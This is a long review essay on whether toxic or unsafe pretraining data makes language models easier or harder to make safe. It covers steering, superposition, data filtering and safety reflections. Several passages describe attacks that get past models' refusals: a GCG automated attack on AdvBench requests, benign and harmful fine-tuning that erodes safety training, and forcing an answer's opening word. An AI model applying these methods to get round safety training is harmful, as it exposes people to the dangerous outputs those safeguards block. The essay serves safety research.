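Li and colleagues plotted the steered models' toxicity on ToxiGen against the share of 4chan in the corpus and found a U-shaped curve. Toxicity falls as the share rises to 10%, then climbs again, though it stays below the clean model's level even at 25%. The researchers call 10% a "sweet spot" for a model and corpus of this size, and advise developers to find their own figure by experiment. They don't recommend 25%, which they included only to make sure they didn't miss the low point.

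The curve for the steered models compares them at the same steering strength, not at the same increase in loss. The paper gives the loss after steering only for the models with 0% and 10%, so the curve can't be redrawn with the increase in loss held fixed. The DPO results are more reassuring because they follow a similar curve and the loss hardly changes. After both SFT and DPO, the lowest score on RealToxicityPrompts is at 10% and the lowest on ToxiGen is at 15%, but the two mixtures differ by well under a point. A minimum somewhere between 10% and 15% would describe the evidence better than one at 10%.

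The main comparison also has a mild selection effect. Li and colleagues chose the 10% model because it had done best on ToxiGen, and then reported its ToxiGen scores. The best of several noisy results tends to overstate a model's true performance. This can't matter much for a lead as big as the one on ToxiGen, but it could matter for leads of a point or two.

A more serious problem for developers is that even the smallest amount of toxic text added, 5%, is a lot. Mendu and colleagues classed far less than 1% of pages as hateful or violent, even in the raw Common Crawl. A developer deciding whether to filter is therefore choosing between a corpus with almost no toxic text and one with slightly more. Li and colleagues didn't test that choice, because they have no results between 0% and 5%.

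The evidence at that end of the scale comes from Welbl and colleagues, and it favours filtering. Their model pretrained on filtered C4 was less toxic than their unfiltered one both before and after steering. The two studies may not contradict each other. A tiny amount of toxic text might be enough to teach a model some bad habits, while a large amount also makes them easier to suppress. But the studies also differ in the source of the toxic text, the steering method and the scoring, and Welbl and colleagues' strictest filter removed most of the corpus. Nobody has tested the whole range of amounts in one experiment.

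### Resistance to an automated attack

Li and colleagues also tested whether toxic pretraining makes a model harder to attack. They used GCG, an automated attack, with 200 harmful requests from AdvBench on the clean model and the 10% model, each with and without strong steering. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80% of the requests with the clean model and 82% with the 10% model. With strong steering, those rates fell to 46% and 38.5%. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that toxic pretraining can make a model more resistant to attack.

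The evidence for this is weak. With steering, the clean model gave in on 92 of the 200 requests and the other model on 77. An unpaired two-proportion test, which treats the results as if each model had faced its own random sample of requests, gives a *p*-value of about 0.13. This means that two equally vulnerable models would show a gap at least this large about one time in eight. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2 percentage points in the clean model's favour to 17 in the other's.

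Since both models were tested on the same 200 requests, a paired test, which uses only the requests on which their results differed, would be more appropriate. If the two models' results were independent, they would differ on about 98 requests, and the paired test would give much the same *p*-value as the unpaired one. If they differed on fewer than about 50, the advantage would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The paper gives only the totals, not the results for each request, so the paired test can't be run.

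Even a significant difference would be hard to interpret. Strong steering left the 10% model with a loss of 3.23, compared with 2.88 for the clean one. A model that writes less coherently will also write fewer usable answers to harmful requests, so incoherence could explain some of the 10% model's apparent resistance. A test at equal loss would have compared the clean model under strong steering with the 10% model under medium steering. In any case, a model isn't well protected if 38.5% of attacks on it succeed. These were also base models with no training in refusal, so the result doesn't show how well a trained assistant would resist attacks.

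### How far the results can be trusted

Li and colleagues say their work gives a "definitive answer" to whether developers should filter toxic text. In a summary for general readers, they write that models trained with some toxic data keep their abilities while being safer. By "safer" they mostly mean that the treated models write fewer toxic continuations. The experiment is good evidence for this in one setting, but there are several reasons to doubt that it settles the general question.

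The models had a billion parameters and were trained on 20 to 26 billion tokens, both far below what developers use today. Li and colleagues suspect that toxicity is hard to control in a clean model because it is rare and has to share space in the activations with unrelated concepts. If that is right, a larger model has more space to begin with and might gain less from added toxic text. They tested only one model size, so their results can't show whether the benefit shrinks as models grow.

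Small models also make it difficult to tell whether toxic text harms general ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing scores 25%, models trained on the same number of tokens scored between 31.2% with no 4chan data and 32.8% with 20%. The paper presents this as evidence that ability is largely unaffected, but it could equally mean that the models knew too little for the exam to detect any harm. The average over eight other tests stayed at 51% or 52% for every mixture, though individual results were noisy. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the clean model scored 58%, the 10% model 50% and the 20% model 57%. All these tests used untreated base models. After steering, SFT or DPO, the only measure of general ability is the loss.

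The models also differed in how much they were trained. The C4 text stayed the same, so adding more 4chan text made training longer, by about 11% for the 10% mixture and 28% for the mixture with the most 4chan. This extra training probably doesn't explain the results, since the 10% model was slightly worse at predicting ordinary web text and far more toxic before treatment. But the check at equal token counts covered only MMLU, and a similar check for toxicity would have been useful.

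The most important control missing from the experiment is a model trained with harmless forum posts. 4chan differs from C4 in many ways besides its toxicity. It is conversational and full of slang, and the board used is mainly about politics. A model could learn to recognise this whole style, and steering could then work by suppressing the style and the toxicity along with it. Toxic text scattered across ordinary web pages might be harder to separate from the rest. Training one model with 2 billion added tokens from a civil forum, and another with the same amount of toxic text from many different places, would show how much of the benefit comes from toxicity itself. Li and colleagues call 4chan almost completely toxic, but they don't report how its posts score on Perspective.

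Li and colleagues scored toxicity with Perspective alone. They chose their toxic text by its source and trained the probes for individual heads on human labels, so neither step relied on Perspective, but the classifier's known faults could still affect the results. Since it misses much veiled hatred, a score of 2.63 doesn't mean that toxicity has almost vanished. Its bias against sentences that name a minority may matter too. When Li and colleagues looked up the words closest to the toxicity direction in their 4chan model, they found "Jew" and "Jews" alongside "stupid". Steering away from that direction might lower the score partly by making the model avoid mentioning Jews. The study has no human ratings of the steered text, which would help to rule this out.

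Small differences in Perspective scores are also unreliable because the classifier changes over time. Hartmann and colleagues report that rescoring one benchmark with a later version of Perspective changed the ranking of its 37 models. A gap as wide as 8 versus 20 would probably remain after a change of version, but the one-point gap on RealToxicityPrompts at equal cost might well reverse.

### Has anyone repeated the experiment?

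Li and colleagues published the study in the proceedings of the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, and no other team appears to have repeated it since. A repeat would take little compute. Twelve training runs of 12 hours on 16 chips come to about 2,300 chip-hours, and a control with harmless forum posts would add a few hundred more. The scoring will be harder to reproduce because Jigsaw is about to close Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts, which will help researchers compare a replacement with the original. But new models will generate new continuations, which nobody will be able to score with Perspective after it closes. A repeat would then have to use another classifier or human raters for all of its models, including the clean ones.

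In a later paper, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers filtered out text related to biological threats and got models that stayed ignorant of the subject even when people tampered with them. They acknowledge that this seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' results, and suggest that filtering can give robust protection when the aim is to keep knowledge out of a model. A model doesn't need special knowledge to be rude, so filtering may do less to prevent toxicity than to prevent help with a weapon.

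When Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens to remove medical knowledge, the filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered one. They had expected the opposite, partly because they read both Longpre and colleagues and Li and colleagues as finding that a model with less undesired content in pretraining is harder to train to refuse properly. But neither of those studies tested how well its models learned to refuse.

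## Why might more toxic text make toxicity easier to control?

To explain their results, Li and colleagues argue that extra toxic text gives toxicity a more distinct direction in the network's activations, so researchers can steer the model harder along that direction before its writing gets worse.

### How a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions

The underlying theory comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which assumes that a network represents each concept, or "feature", as a direction in its activations. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to each other, and a language model needs far more concepts than that. It can fit them in by letting the directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, which means that when one concept is present, the activations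 also look a little as if the overlapping concepts were present. Interference does little harm if each concept is rare, because two overlapping concepts then seldom occur together.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues tested the idea on tiny networks that compressed a list of features and then reconstructed it. One network had to fit five equally common features into two dimensions, and it arranged their directions as a regular pentagon. Making one feature more common moved the other directions away from it, and making it rarer moved them closer. Once that feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the network stopped representing it.

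Li and colleagues' argument applies this to toxicity in four steps:

1. A language model has more concepts than dimensions, so some of their directions overlap.
2. A rare concept gets less space than a common one, so its direction overlaps more with others. Toxicity is rare in filtered web text.
3. Steering along an overlapping direction also shifts the model along other concepts' directions, which damages its writing.
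4. More toxic text gives toxicity a cleaner direction, so the same cut in toxicity does less damage.

The claim about side effects has good support. In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) tested Google's Gemma 3 models on 28 scales, such as ugly to beautiful and cruel to kind. They shifted a word's internal representation along one scale and asked the model to judge the word on another. Shifting "winter" toward beautiful, for example, also made the model more likely to call it kind. The side effect was larger when the two scales' directions overlapped more. In the smallest model, it averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs.

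### Measuring the overlap

Li and colleagues call their measure of overlap "entanglement". If every direction *v* has length 1, the product *vᵢ · vⱼ* is the cosine of the angle between two of them. It is 0 for directions at right angles, 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones. A concept's entanglement is its largest overlap with any other concept, ignoring the sign:

*Eᵢ* = max |*vᵢ · vⱼ*| over all *j* ≠ *i*

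Ignoring the sign makes sense for steering, because a push away from one concept is a push towards its opposite.

Suppose a model has to represent toxicity, politics and medicine in two dimensions. If the three directions are 120° apart, every pair has a cosine of −0.5. Now suppose instead that politics is at 10°, medicine at −10° and toxicity at 90°.

| Arrangement | Toxicity | Politics | Medicine | Average entanglement |
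|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Toxicity set apart | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.68 |

In the second arrangement, moving one unit away from toxicity shifts the model by only 0.17 along politics or medicine, compared with 0.5 in the first. But politics and medicine are now hard to tell apart, and the average entanglement is higher.

There is a mathematical limit, called the Welch bound, on how far *N* directions can avoid each other in *M* dimensions when *N* is larger than *M*:

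largest overlap ≥ √[(*N* − *M*) / (*M*(*N* − 1))]

For three directions in two dimensions, the limit is 0.5, so even spacing is the best arrangement. For 12 directions in four dimensions, the limit is √(8/44), or about 0.43.

The average entanglement can't fall below this limit either. Li and colleagues say so too, but their argument doesn't establish it, because a lower limit on the largest of several numbers doesn't put the same limit on their average. A proof can instead start from the fact that the overlap between two concepts can't exceed the entanglement of either, so (*vᵢ · vⱼ*)² is at most *EᵢEⱼ*. Over all ordered pairs, the squared overlaps sum to at least *N*(*N* − *M*)/*M*, which is the result behind the Welch bound, so the products *EᵢEⱼ* must sum to at least as much. If the average entanglement is *Ē*, those products sum to at most *N*(*N* − 1)*Ē*², which they reach when every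 concept is equally entangled. *Ē* therefore has the same lower limit as the largest overlap.

Twelve directions can't reach the bound of 0.43 in four dimensions. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) points out that directions in *M* dimensions can meet the bound exactly only if there are no more than *M*(*M* + 1)/2 of them, which is 10 for four dimensions.

A network can learn a concept well even when the concept's entanglement is high. In Elhage and colleagues' networks, two features often pointed in exactly opposite directions, which gives both the worst possible entanglement score of 1. The networks still worked well because their last step replaces negative numbers with zero, which removes the interference between the two features.

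### The toy experiment

To test whether rarity increases entanglement, Li and colleagues trained very small transformers, the type of network used in language models. Each had four layers and four dimensions for its running representation of the text. The training data came from three cyclic Markov chains, which are random processes that produce each symbol from the one before. The chains used the same four symbols but followed different rules. Each combination of a chain and a symbol counts as a feature, which makes 12 features in four dimensions. One chain supplied less data than the others, and the researchers varied how much less. They trained ten models with different random seeds on each mixture.

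As the rare chain's share of the data grew, the entanglement of its features fell sharply toward the average for the other features. This fits the pentagon experiment and supports the claim that rare concepts overlap more.

The toy experiment doesn't show that extra data gives a concept a clean direction. The rare features only came to resemble the common ones, which had an average entanglement of about 0.8, nearly twice the theoretical minimum. Li and colleagues also didn't steer these models, so the experiment can't show whether lower entanglement makes a concept easier to control.

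The paper is also unclear about which directions it compares. It counts 12 features but describes averaging their directions over the four symbols, which would leave three directions, one per chain. Three directions can fit into four dimensions without overlap, so lack of space couldn't explain an entanglement of 0.8 between them.

### Is a real model that crowded?

A real model has many more dimensions. Li and colleagues report a width of 1,024 for their Olmo-1B models. When concepts vastly outnumber dimensions, the Welch bound is close to 1/√*M*, or about 0.03 at this width. Their steering acts on single attention heads, which are narrower. If the 16 heads in a layer divide the width equally, each has 64 dimensions and a bound of about 0.13. Both figures are far below the toy model's 0.43. In *SynthSAEBench*, a 2026 benchmark built on synthetic activations, even randomly chosen directions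 were nearly perpendicular when the space was wide enough.

Rare concepts could still overlap with others even in a large representation space. Liu and colleagues trained toy networks on 1,000 or more features of unequal frequency. The most common features ended up nearly perpendicular to each other, while the rarer ones overlapped more. In real language models with 100 million to 70 billion parameters, they found that the overlap between tokens' output vectors shrinks as the models get wider. If toxicity behaves the same way, larger models should gain less from added toxic text.

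Some overlap comes from relations between concepts rather than from crowding. Kozlowski and colleagues found cosines between 0.1 and 0.3 for many pairs of scales, and the pairs that overlapped most tended to be ones that people also associate. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models use such alignment to encode relations between concepts. Alignment can also help a network reconstruct its input. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues trained small networks to compress lists of the words in Wikipedia passages. "December" and "Christmas" often appear together, and the network aligned them so that the presence of one helped it reconstruct the other.

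Toxicity probably overlaps with anger, contempt and the names of groups that people often insult. Adding 4chan posts wouldn't remove those overlaps and might strengthen them, since the board mixes abuse with politics. The toy experiment can't test this because its chains have no shared meaning. Li and colleagues didn't report measuring how much toxicity overlaps with other concepts in the Olmo-1B models they steered, so it is unknown whether adding 4chan text reduced entanglement in those models.

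### The evidence inside Olmo-1B

Li and colleagues instead compared how well their probes on the 384 attention heads detected toxicity in two of the models, one trained with no 4chan data and one with 25%. On average, the probes were more accurate in the 4chan model, by 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points (95% confidence interval, *p* = 0.0002). Each probe was tested on about 1,800 statements, so it classified an average of 12 to 21 more of them correctly in the 4chan model.

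The *p*-value makes this sound more certain than it is. It concerns the difference between heads, and the heads within a model all come from the same training, so it doesn't measure how much the average would vary if Li and colleagues retrained the models. They trained only two models on each mixture.

This small average gain may still help explain why steering worked so much better on the 4chan model, because steering used only the 30 heads with the most accurate probes, and the 4chan model had more heads at the top of the accuracy range. Those 30 heads would each have improved by about 12 points if they accounted for the entire gain, which could matter a great deal, but by less than one point if every head improved equally. The paper plots the distribution but doesn't give the accuracy of the 30 best heads in either model.

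The choice of models also weakens the evidence. Steering worked best on the model with 10% 4chan data, but the probe results come from the one with 25%. Beyond 10%, the models kept getting better at identifying toxic statements, but the steered models became more toxic again, so better recognition can't be the only factor in how well steering works. The starting level of toxicity may matter too, since it rose over most of the same range and could have outweighed the benefit of a cleaner direction.

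Even a highly accurate probe doesn't guarantee that steering will work. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) trained probes on a Gemma model that were more than 93% accurate at every layer, yet steering at the early layers had no effect. A better predictor was whether the concept could already be read through the model's output layer, which turns activations into probabilities for the next token. Across 24 concepts and five models, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the effect of steering. The concepts were simple, with one-word answers, such as which continent a place is in, so the result may not hold for a concept as diffuse as toxicity.

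In a related test, Li and colleagues used labelled online comments to find a toxicity direction in each of the two models, then listed the 50 tokens whose output vectors were closest to that direction. They counted about 6 toxic tokens in the clean model and about 11 in the 4chan model. This measure is closer than probe accuracy to what Billa found to matter, but the counts are small. If each token were an independent draw, a gap this large would appear by chance about a quarter of the time.

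The count also depends on judgement. The clean model's list includes "hate" and "fool", and the 4chan model's includes "stupid" and "mock". The paper doesn't identify the tokens it counted, but reaching 11 for the 4chan model seems to require counting some like "worst", "dying" or "Jews". A group's name near the toxicity direction shows that the model associates the group with abuse, which is hardly a better understanding of toxicity.

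### Does more data make a concept easier to steer?

The best evidence that frequency affects how models represent concepts comes from research on facts. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) examined about two dozen relations, such as the one between a country and its largest city. For each relation, the researchers counted how often the paired names appeared together in the training data. They then tested whether a single linear formula could approximate how the model gets from one name to the other. Their main measure was how often editing the model's activations with the formula changed its answer to the one they wanted, so the measure is partly a test of control.

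The more often the names appeared together, the more often the edits worked (*r* = 0.82). The edits became very likely to work once the average pair had appeared together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J (6 billion parameters), and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. The stage of training at which a relation passed the threshold made little difference.

For rare facts, a model could give the right answer even though the edits didn't work well. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but the edits worked only 44% of the time. Each star appeared with its constellation only about 21 times on average in the training data. Similarly, a clean model might recognise toxicity fairly well but still be hard for researchers to control.

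But toxicity is much more common than those facts, even in a filtered corpus. If 0.2% to 0.3% of C4 pages are hateful or violent, as Mendu and colleagues estimated, and those pages are of average length, Li and colleagues' 20 billion tokens of C4 contained 40 to 60 million tokens of such text. That is probably tens of thousands of pages, well above Merullo and colleagues' thresholds. Toxicity is a much broader concept than a pair of names and may need more examples, but the thresholds still make it less obvious that the clean model had too little toxic text to learn from. Merullo and colleagues also studied existing models, so they can't rule out that common facts differ from rare ones in some other way that matters.

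No study from 2026 appears to have varied how often a concept occurs in pretraining and then measured how well steering works. Several have looked at what makes steering succeed in finished models, and their results point to separation more than entanglement. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested six models on 38 datasets about personality, truthfulness and safety. They measured separation by comparing the distance between the average activations for wanted and unwanted answers with the spread within each group:

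separation = (distance between the averages)² / (variance of wanted + variance of unwanted)

Steering worked better where separation was greater (*r* = 0.76). Similarly, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that, across 36 datasets, steering worked best when the pairs of examples all pointed in roughly the same direction.

Bhattarai and Alhanai then created artificial activations for which they knew the true direction of the concept. Separation correlated strongly with how accurately the usual method recovered that direction (a rank correlation of 0.91), but not with the largest overlap between features (−0.01). This counts against the idea that overlap determines whether steering works. However, it does not directly test Li and colleagues' account, because it uses the largest overlap among all the features rather than the target concept's own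 overlap. Bhattarai and Alhanai also measured how far steering moved a model's answers, but did not check whether it damaged the model's writing, where entanglement should matter most.

If 4chan text moved toxic and benign statements further apart in Olmo-1B, that could explain much of the result without any change in entanglement. The same steering strength would then cut toxicity more but also raise the loss more, as it did at medium and strong settings. If 4chan text instead made the toxicity direction less entangled, steering should raise the loss less for the same cut in toxicity. This held throughout on ToxiGen but not on RealToxicityPrompts.

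### Other explanations for the gain

The 4chan models also had more toxicity to remove, but that can't explain why the 4chan model ended up less toxic than the clean one. Starting levels can limit what steering achieves. When Billa steered a model towards the word "she", for example, there was little effect, apparently because the word already had a probability of about 40%. But the clean Olmo model still had plenty of toxicity to remove.

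A better match between the training data and the test is a more plausible explanation. The words near the toxicity direction suggest that many of the 4chan posts attacked minority groups, as ToxiGen's toxic statements do, so a direction learned from ToxiGen might suit the 4chan models especially well. The choice of examples used to find a direction can have a large effect by itself. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) steered Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards or away from refusing requests, using directions from seven safety datasets. On a scale from 0 to 1, success ranged from 0.67 to 0.96 depending on the dataset. If a good match explains the gain in Olmo-1B, that gain should shrink when researchers use a different kind of abuse, such as threats or sexual harassment, both to find the direction and to test the models.

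A wider range of language in the training data might explain why a plain instruction and DPO also worked better on the 4chan models. A model trained on forum posts as well as web pages may learn to tell hostile and friendly styles apart, and an instruction or a set of preferences could then select the friendlier one. Matching can't easily explain these results, since neither method used ToxiGen.

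Besides running the missing control with harmless forum posts, researchers could test with little compute whether the gain is specific to toxicity. They could train probes on models like Li and colleagues' for concepts unrelated to abuse, such as sarcasm, formality or whether a text contains a question. If adding 4chan text also improves those probes by about a point, the gain for toxicity is probably part of a general improvement. If only the toxicity probes improve, the extra toxic examples are the more likely cause.

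## Are models trained only on safe text safer?

Unlike Welbl and colleagues or Li and colleagues, Maini and colleagues trained their models to refuse harmful requests, then tested how well the refusals survived benign fine-tuning. The model pretrained on only the safest text complied with more harmful requests than the model pretrained on everything.

### Five corpora and one test

Maini and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models using the recipe of SmolLM2, a family of small open models. Their raw corpus combined educational web pages with programming questions, mathematics and synthetic text. They scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe), taking the higher of two ratings. One rating came from a language model that followed written criteria, and the other from a small classifier trained on labelled examples. For the safe-only model, they kept only the text that scored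 0.

Every model then went through the same kind of supervised fine-tuning, on ordinary conversations mixed with examples of refusing harmful requests. Immediately afterwards, the model pretrained on raw text complied with 1.6% of harmful requests, and the model with all the new pretraining data with 0.7%. Larger differences appeared only after benign fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

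| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after fine-tuning on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Raw text | 38.8% |
| Text scoring 0 only | 43.8% |
| Text scoring 0, plus rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |

The last figure is uncertain, because the paper gives 20.0% in its text and 23.0% in its charts. (With warning markers added to unsafe passages and a way of generating text that steers clear of them, the rate fell to about 8%.)

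The rewritten text came from pages that scored 1 to 3. A language model turned each page into something like a podcast script, a textbook chapter or a conversation, with instructions to explain why sensitive ideas were sensitive and to make every sentence safe even out of context. The original caption of the lynching postcard names Duluth, gives the year, describes the bodies and notes that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the part of the rewritten conversation that Maini and colleagues print, the parent explains that lynchings were a painful part of the country's history and connects them to racism, but the town, the year and the number of victims are left out.

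Maini and colleagues turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which one person makes a harmful request and the other politely refuses and explains why. For the moral lessons, a model turned those dialogues into short articles of the kind an educational website might publish. Adding rewritten text to the safe-only corpus lowered the attack success rate by 10.2 percentage points, adding refusals lowered it by another 8.5, and adding moral lessons lowered it by 5.1 at most. These figures don't support the paper's claim that the moral lessons brought the largest gain. Each addition came on top of the previous ones, so a different order might have produced different gains.

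### Why did the safe-only model do worse?

Maini and colleagues argue that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns can't learn how to respond to them. That may be right, but the experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that removing unsafe text didn't make the model safer by itself. It is much weaker evidence that raw toxic text helps, because the three most robust models in the table trained on text that explained or refused the harm in place of the original harmful pages, and they did better than the model trained on the originals. Nobody trained a model on the raw corpus plus the refusals and moral lessons, so it is unknown whether removing the originals contributed to the best result.

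The safe-only corpus also excluded a lot of text that wasn't toxic. Under the scoring criteria, a page scored 1 for mild swearing or a passing reference to alcohol, and 2 for unqualified medical or legal advice or a brief mention of political or religious beliefs. A model trained only on pages that scored 0 would have read little about many of the subjects of harmful requests. Maini and colleagues also used the higher of two ratings for each page, which removed still more harmless text, a loss they accepted in order to keep harmful text out. Language models can also rate safety inaccurately. One small model that the researchers tried as a rater gave a page of Christmas worksheets for kindergarten a score of 3 for "illegal activity".

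The researchers don't state how large the safe-only corpus was. They scored 600 billion tokens and produced more than 100 billion tokens of rewritten text. If they rewrote each page once, at about its original length, the filter removed at least a sixth of the corpus. It is also unclear whether they repeated some pages in the safe-only model's training to make up the difference.

A general loss of ability can't explain the result, because the safe-only model averaged 42.7% on nine standard tests and the raw-text model 42.8%. There is also little sign of the significant loss of factual knowledge that Maini and colleagues warn can come from training only on safe text. The safe-only model scored 34.6% on trivia questions, against 35.2% for the raw-text model.

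The gap of 5 percentage points could also be partly noise. Maini and colleagues report no repeated training runs, and the published settings for their finished model, *SafeLM-1.7B*, list a single random seed. They also don't say how many harmful requests they used. If they used 500, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in nine, even if retraining always gave the same result.

Benign fine-tuning also adds noise, because some models lose much more of their safety training than others for reasons that have little to do with toxic text. In *DataShield* (2026), fine-tuning on a set of ordinary instructions severely damaged the safety of Qwen2.5 but did no obvious damage to that of Llama 3. This kind of variation could explain the rise from 38.8% to 43.8%, but the drop from 43.8% to 20.0% is probably too large for it to explain.

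Minder and colleagues filtered out harmful documents without having to replace them with other text. Their filtered and unfiltered models processed the same documents in the same order, but they switched off the filtered model's training signal on every document that scored 3 or more on Maini and colleagues' scale, so it never learned to predict those documents. Both models were less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safety training) than versions that learned from the harmful documents together with short comments reflecting on them. Filtering also had little effect on which values the model's choices favored in moral dilemmas. The filtered and unfiltered models' choices both favored learning and creativity most, while those of models trained with the comments from the start of pretraining favored truthfulness and justice most.

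So the treatments that worked best in both studies added something to the corpus. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) studied when to add it by keeping the data fixed and varying the timing.

### Harmful answers from harmless facts

A filter that worked perfectly might still not be enough, because a model can combine harmless facts into a harmful answer. This is hard to study with web text, since people disagree about what counts as harmful and no one can be sure that a filter has caught everything. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, therefore invented a small world in which both are known exactly. (They are a different team from the one that ran the 4chan experiment.)

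MedSafetyWorld is a world of compounds and the health outcomes they cause, some safe and some unsafe. A statement can run forward, from compound to outcome, or in reverse, from outcome to compound.

| | Safe outcome | Unsafe outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Drug A leads to lower blood pressure | Drug B leads to heart failure |
| Reverse | Lower blood pressure can be produced by drug A | Heart failure can be caused by drug B |

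Only the reverse statement about an unsafe outcome counts as harmful, because it tells someone how to hurt another person. The forward statement about drug B is an ordinary side-effect warning that a patient might need.

The researchers pretrained models of 135 million parameters from scratch on about 2.5 billion tokens of such statements, written in many wordings. They then trained the models to answer legitimate questions and refuse harmful ones. All of them learned to refuse harmful questions asked directly. To get past the refusals, the researchers either wrote the first word of the answer and let the model continue, or fine-tuned the model on benign data.

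| Treatment of the pretraining data | Attack success with a forced opening | Attack success after benign fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Remove harmful statements | 30.60% | 43.20% |
| Rewrite harmful statements | 43.00% | 62.00% |
| Remove everything about unsafe outcomes | close to 0 | close to 0 |
| Remove harmful statements, add safety reflections | 7.60% | 2.20% |

The model in the first row gave harmful answers that had never appeared in its pretraining data. The likely route has three steps:

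1. The model reads many safe facts in both directions and learns that a statement about a compound and its outcome can be turned round.
2. It reads, as a warning, that drug B leads to heart failure.
3. Asked what causes heart failure, it turns the warning round and answers "drug B".

Safety training teaches the model to refuse at the third step, but it doesn't remove the fact or the ability to reverse it, so an attack that gets past the refusal can still get the answer. The third row of the table supports this account, since the attacks almost never succeeded when the model had no warning to reverse. Removing the reverse statements about safe outcomes instead would have been a further test. If the model learned to reverse facts from those statements, it should have lost the ability.

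Removing everything about unsafe outcomes also lowered accuracy on legitimate questions from 73.46% to 53.89%. Li, Tang and colleagues treat this as severe damage to the model's usefulness, which it would be for a medical assistant. But some of the legitimate questions were about side effects, which the model could not have learned. If a third of the questions were about side effects, and the model got all of those wrong but did as well as before on the rest, its accuracy would have fallen to about 49%. The drop is therefore about as large as the missing facts would cause, and there is no need to suppose the model became worse at anything else.

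These percentages are weak evidence of how often real models would do the same, because a model that reads almost nothing but facts about compounds, many of them in both directions, gets far more practice at reversing them than a model trained on the web. The experiment shows that this can happen and that a filter that examines statements one at a time can't prevent it.

It is less clear how this applies to toxic language. The harmful answer in MedSafetyWorld is a fact that a model either knows or can work out, but an insult doesn't depend on any hidden fact. A model that had never read an insult might still write a cruel remark by drawing on what it knows people are ashamed of, but nobody has run an equivalent experiment on toxicity.

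### Why did rewriting help in one study and not the other?

Rewriting harmful text lowered the attack success rate in Maini and colleagues' experiment, but in MedSafetyWorld it did worse than deleting the text. The most likely reason is that the two teams rewrote the text differently.

In MedSafetyWorld, the rewritten statement calls the unsafe outcome dangerous but still links it to the compound that causes it. The training text therefore states which drug causes heart failure, in the same direction as the harmful question, whereas the filtered model had to infer this. Maini and colleagues told their rewriting model to keep the main ideas but omit or soften anything that could teach bad behaviour, and the postcard suggests that details were often lost. They also excluded the worst pages, those scoring 4 or 5, from rewriting.

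The studies also used different fine-tuning data. Maini and colleagues used mathematics problems, while Li, Tang and colleagues used safe questions that run from outcome to compound, the same form as the harmful questions. Training a model to answer questions in that form probably weakens its refusals of such questions faster than training it on mathematics does, which may help explain why the rates in MedSafetyWorld were so high after fine-tuning. The choice of fine-tuning data can't explain why rewriting did worse than filtering, because the same gap appeared when the researchers only forced the opening word and did no fine-tuning.

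The two results also have different baselines. Maini and colleagues' model trained on rewritten text complied with a third of harmful requests, compared with 43.8% for their baseline model. The rate fell much further only when they added refusals and moral lessons.

Li, Tang and colleagues could easily test the main explanation by adding a version of MedSafetyWorld in which the rewriting drops the compound's name. If the retained fact is the problem, that version should do about as well as filtering. Maini and colleagues' kind of rewriting is a closer match for toxic language, because the harm in an insult lies mostly in its wording, and a rewrite can explain why a remark is cruel without repeating it.

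### Teaching a model to check itself

The safety reflections in the last row of the MedSafetyWorld table are short verdicts inserted into the training text at regular intervals. For their experiments on real text, Li, Tang and colleagues split each document into passages of up to about 100 words and used a small safety classifier to judge each one. After each passage they inserted the verdict, either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with the type of harm. After an unsafe verdict they also added a marker that ends the text, so that the model would learn to stop there. During SFT, they put similar verdicts into the example answers, beginning with one on the user's request. The finished model produces these verdicts as it writes, so it can flag a harmful answer partway through and stop.

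In MedSafetyWorld, this approach reduced attack success after fine-tuning to 2.20%, with 75.00% accuracy on legitimate questions. The model had the same facts as the filtered one and could presumably still work out the harmful answers, but it had learned to recognize them and stop.

The method also worked on real text. The researchers pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages with reflections, and compared it with an ordinary model and with Maini and colleagues' finished model. All three refused nearly every direct harmful request. After the researchers fine-tuned them on harmful answers, the attack success rate rose above 75% for the two models without reflections but reached only 7% for the model with them.

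That comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the reflections. All the models had a few of their original SFT examples mixed into the new training data, but only the model with reflections also had every answer start with a cue to check for safety. A company that keeps control of its model can use both measures, but anyone who downloads the model can leave them out. Without them, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 20.75% after benign fine-tuning and from 7% to 79.50% after harmful fine-tuning.

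Li, Tang and colleagues also trained a model on the reflections only during post-training. It identified 80.35% of unsafe responses in a classification test, compared with 91.22% for the model also trained on them during pretraining. The second model raised slightly more false alarms, with 94.89% of its unsafe verdicts correct, compared with 97.75% for the first. Under attack, the second model was less likely to mistake harmful text for safe text and less likely to stop checking. This is some of the more direct evidence that a model better at recognising harm can be better at avoiding it, although the researchers designed the training to link the two.

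### Training against toxic text

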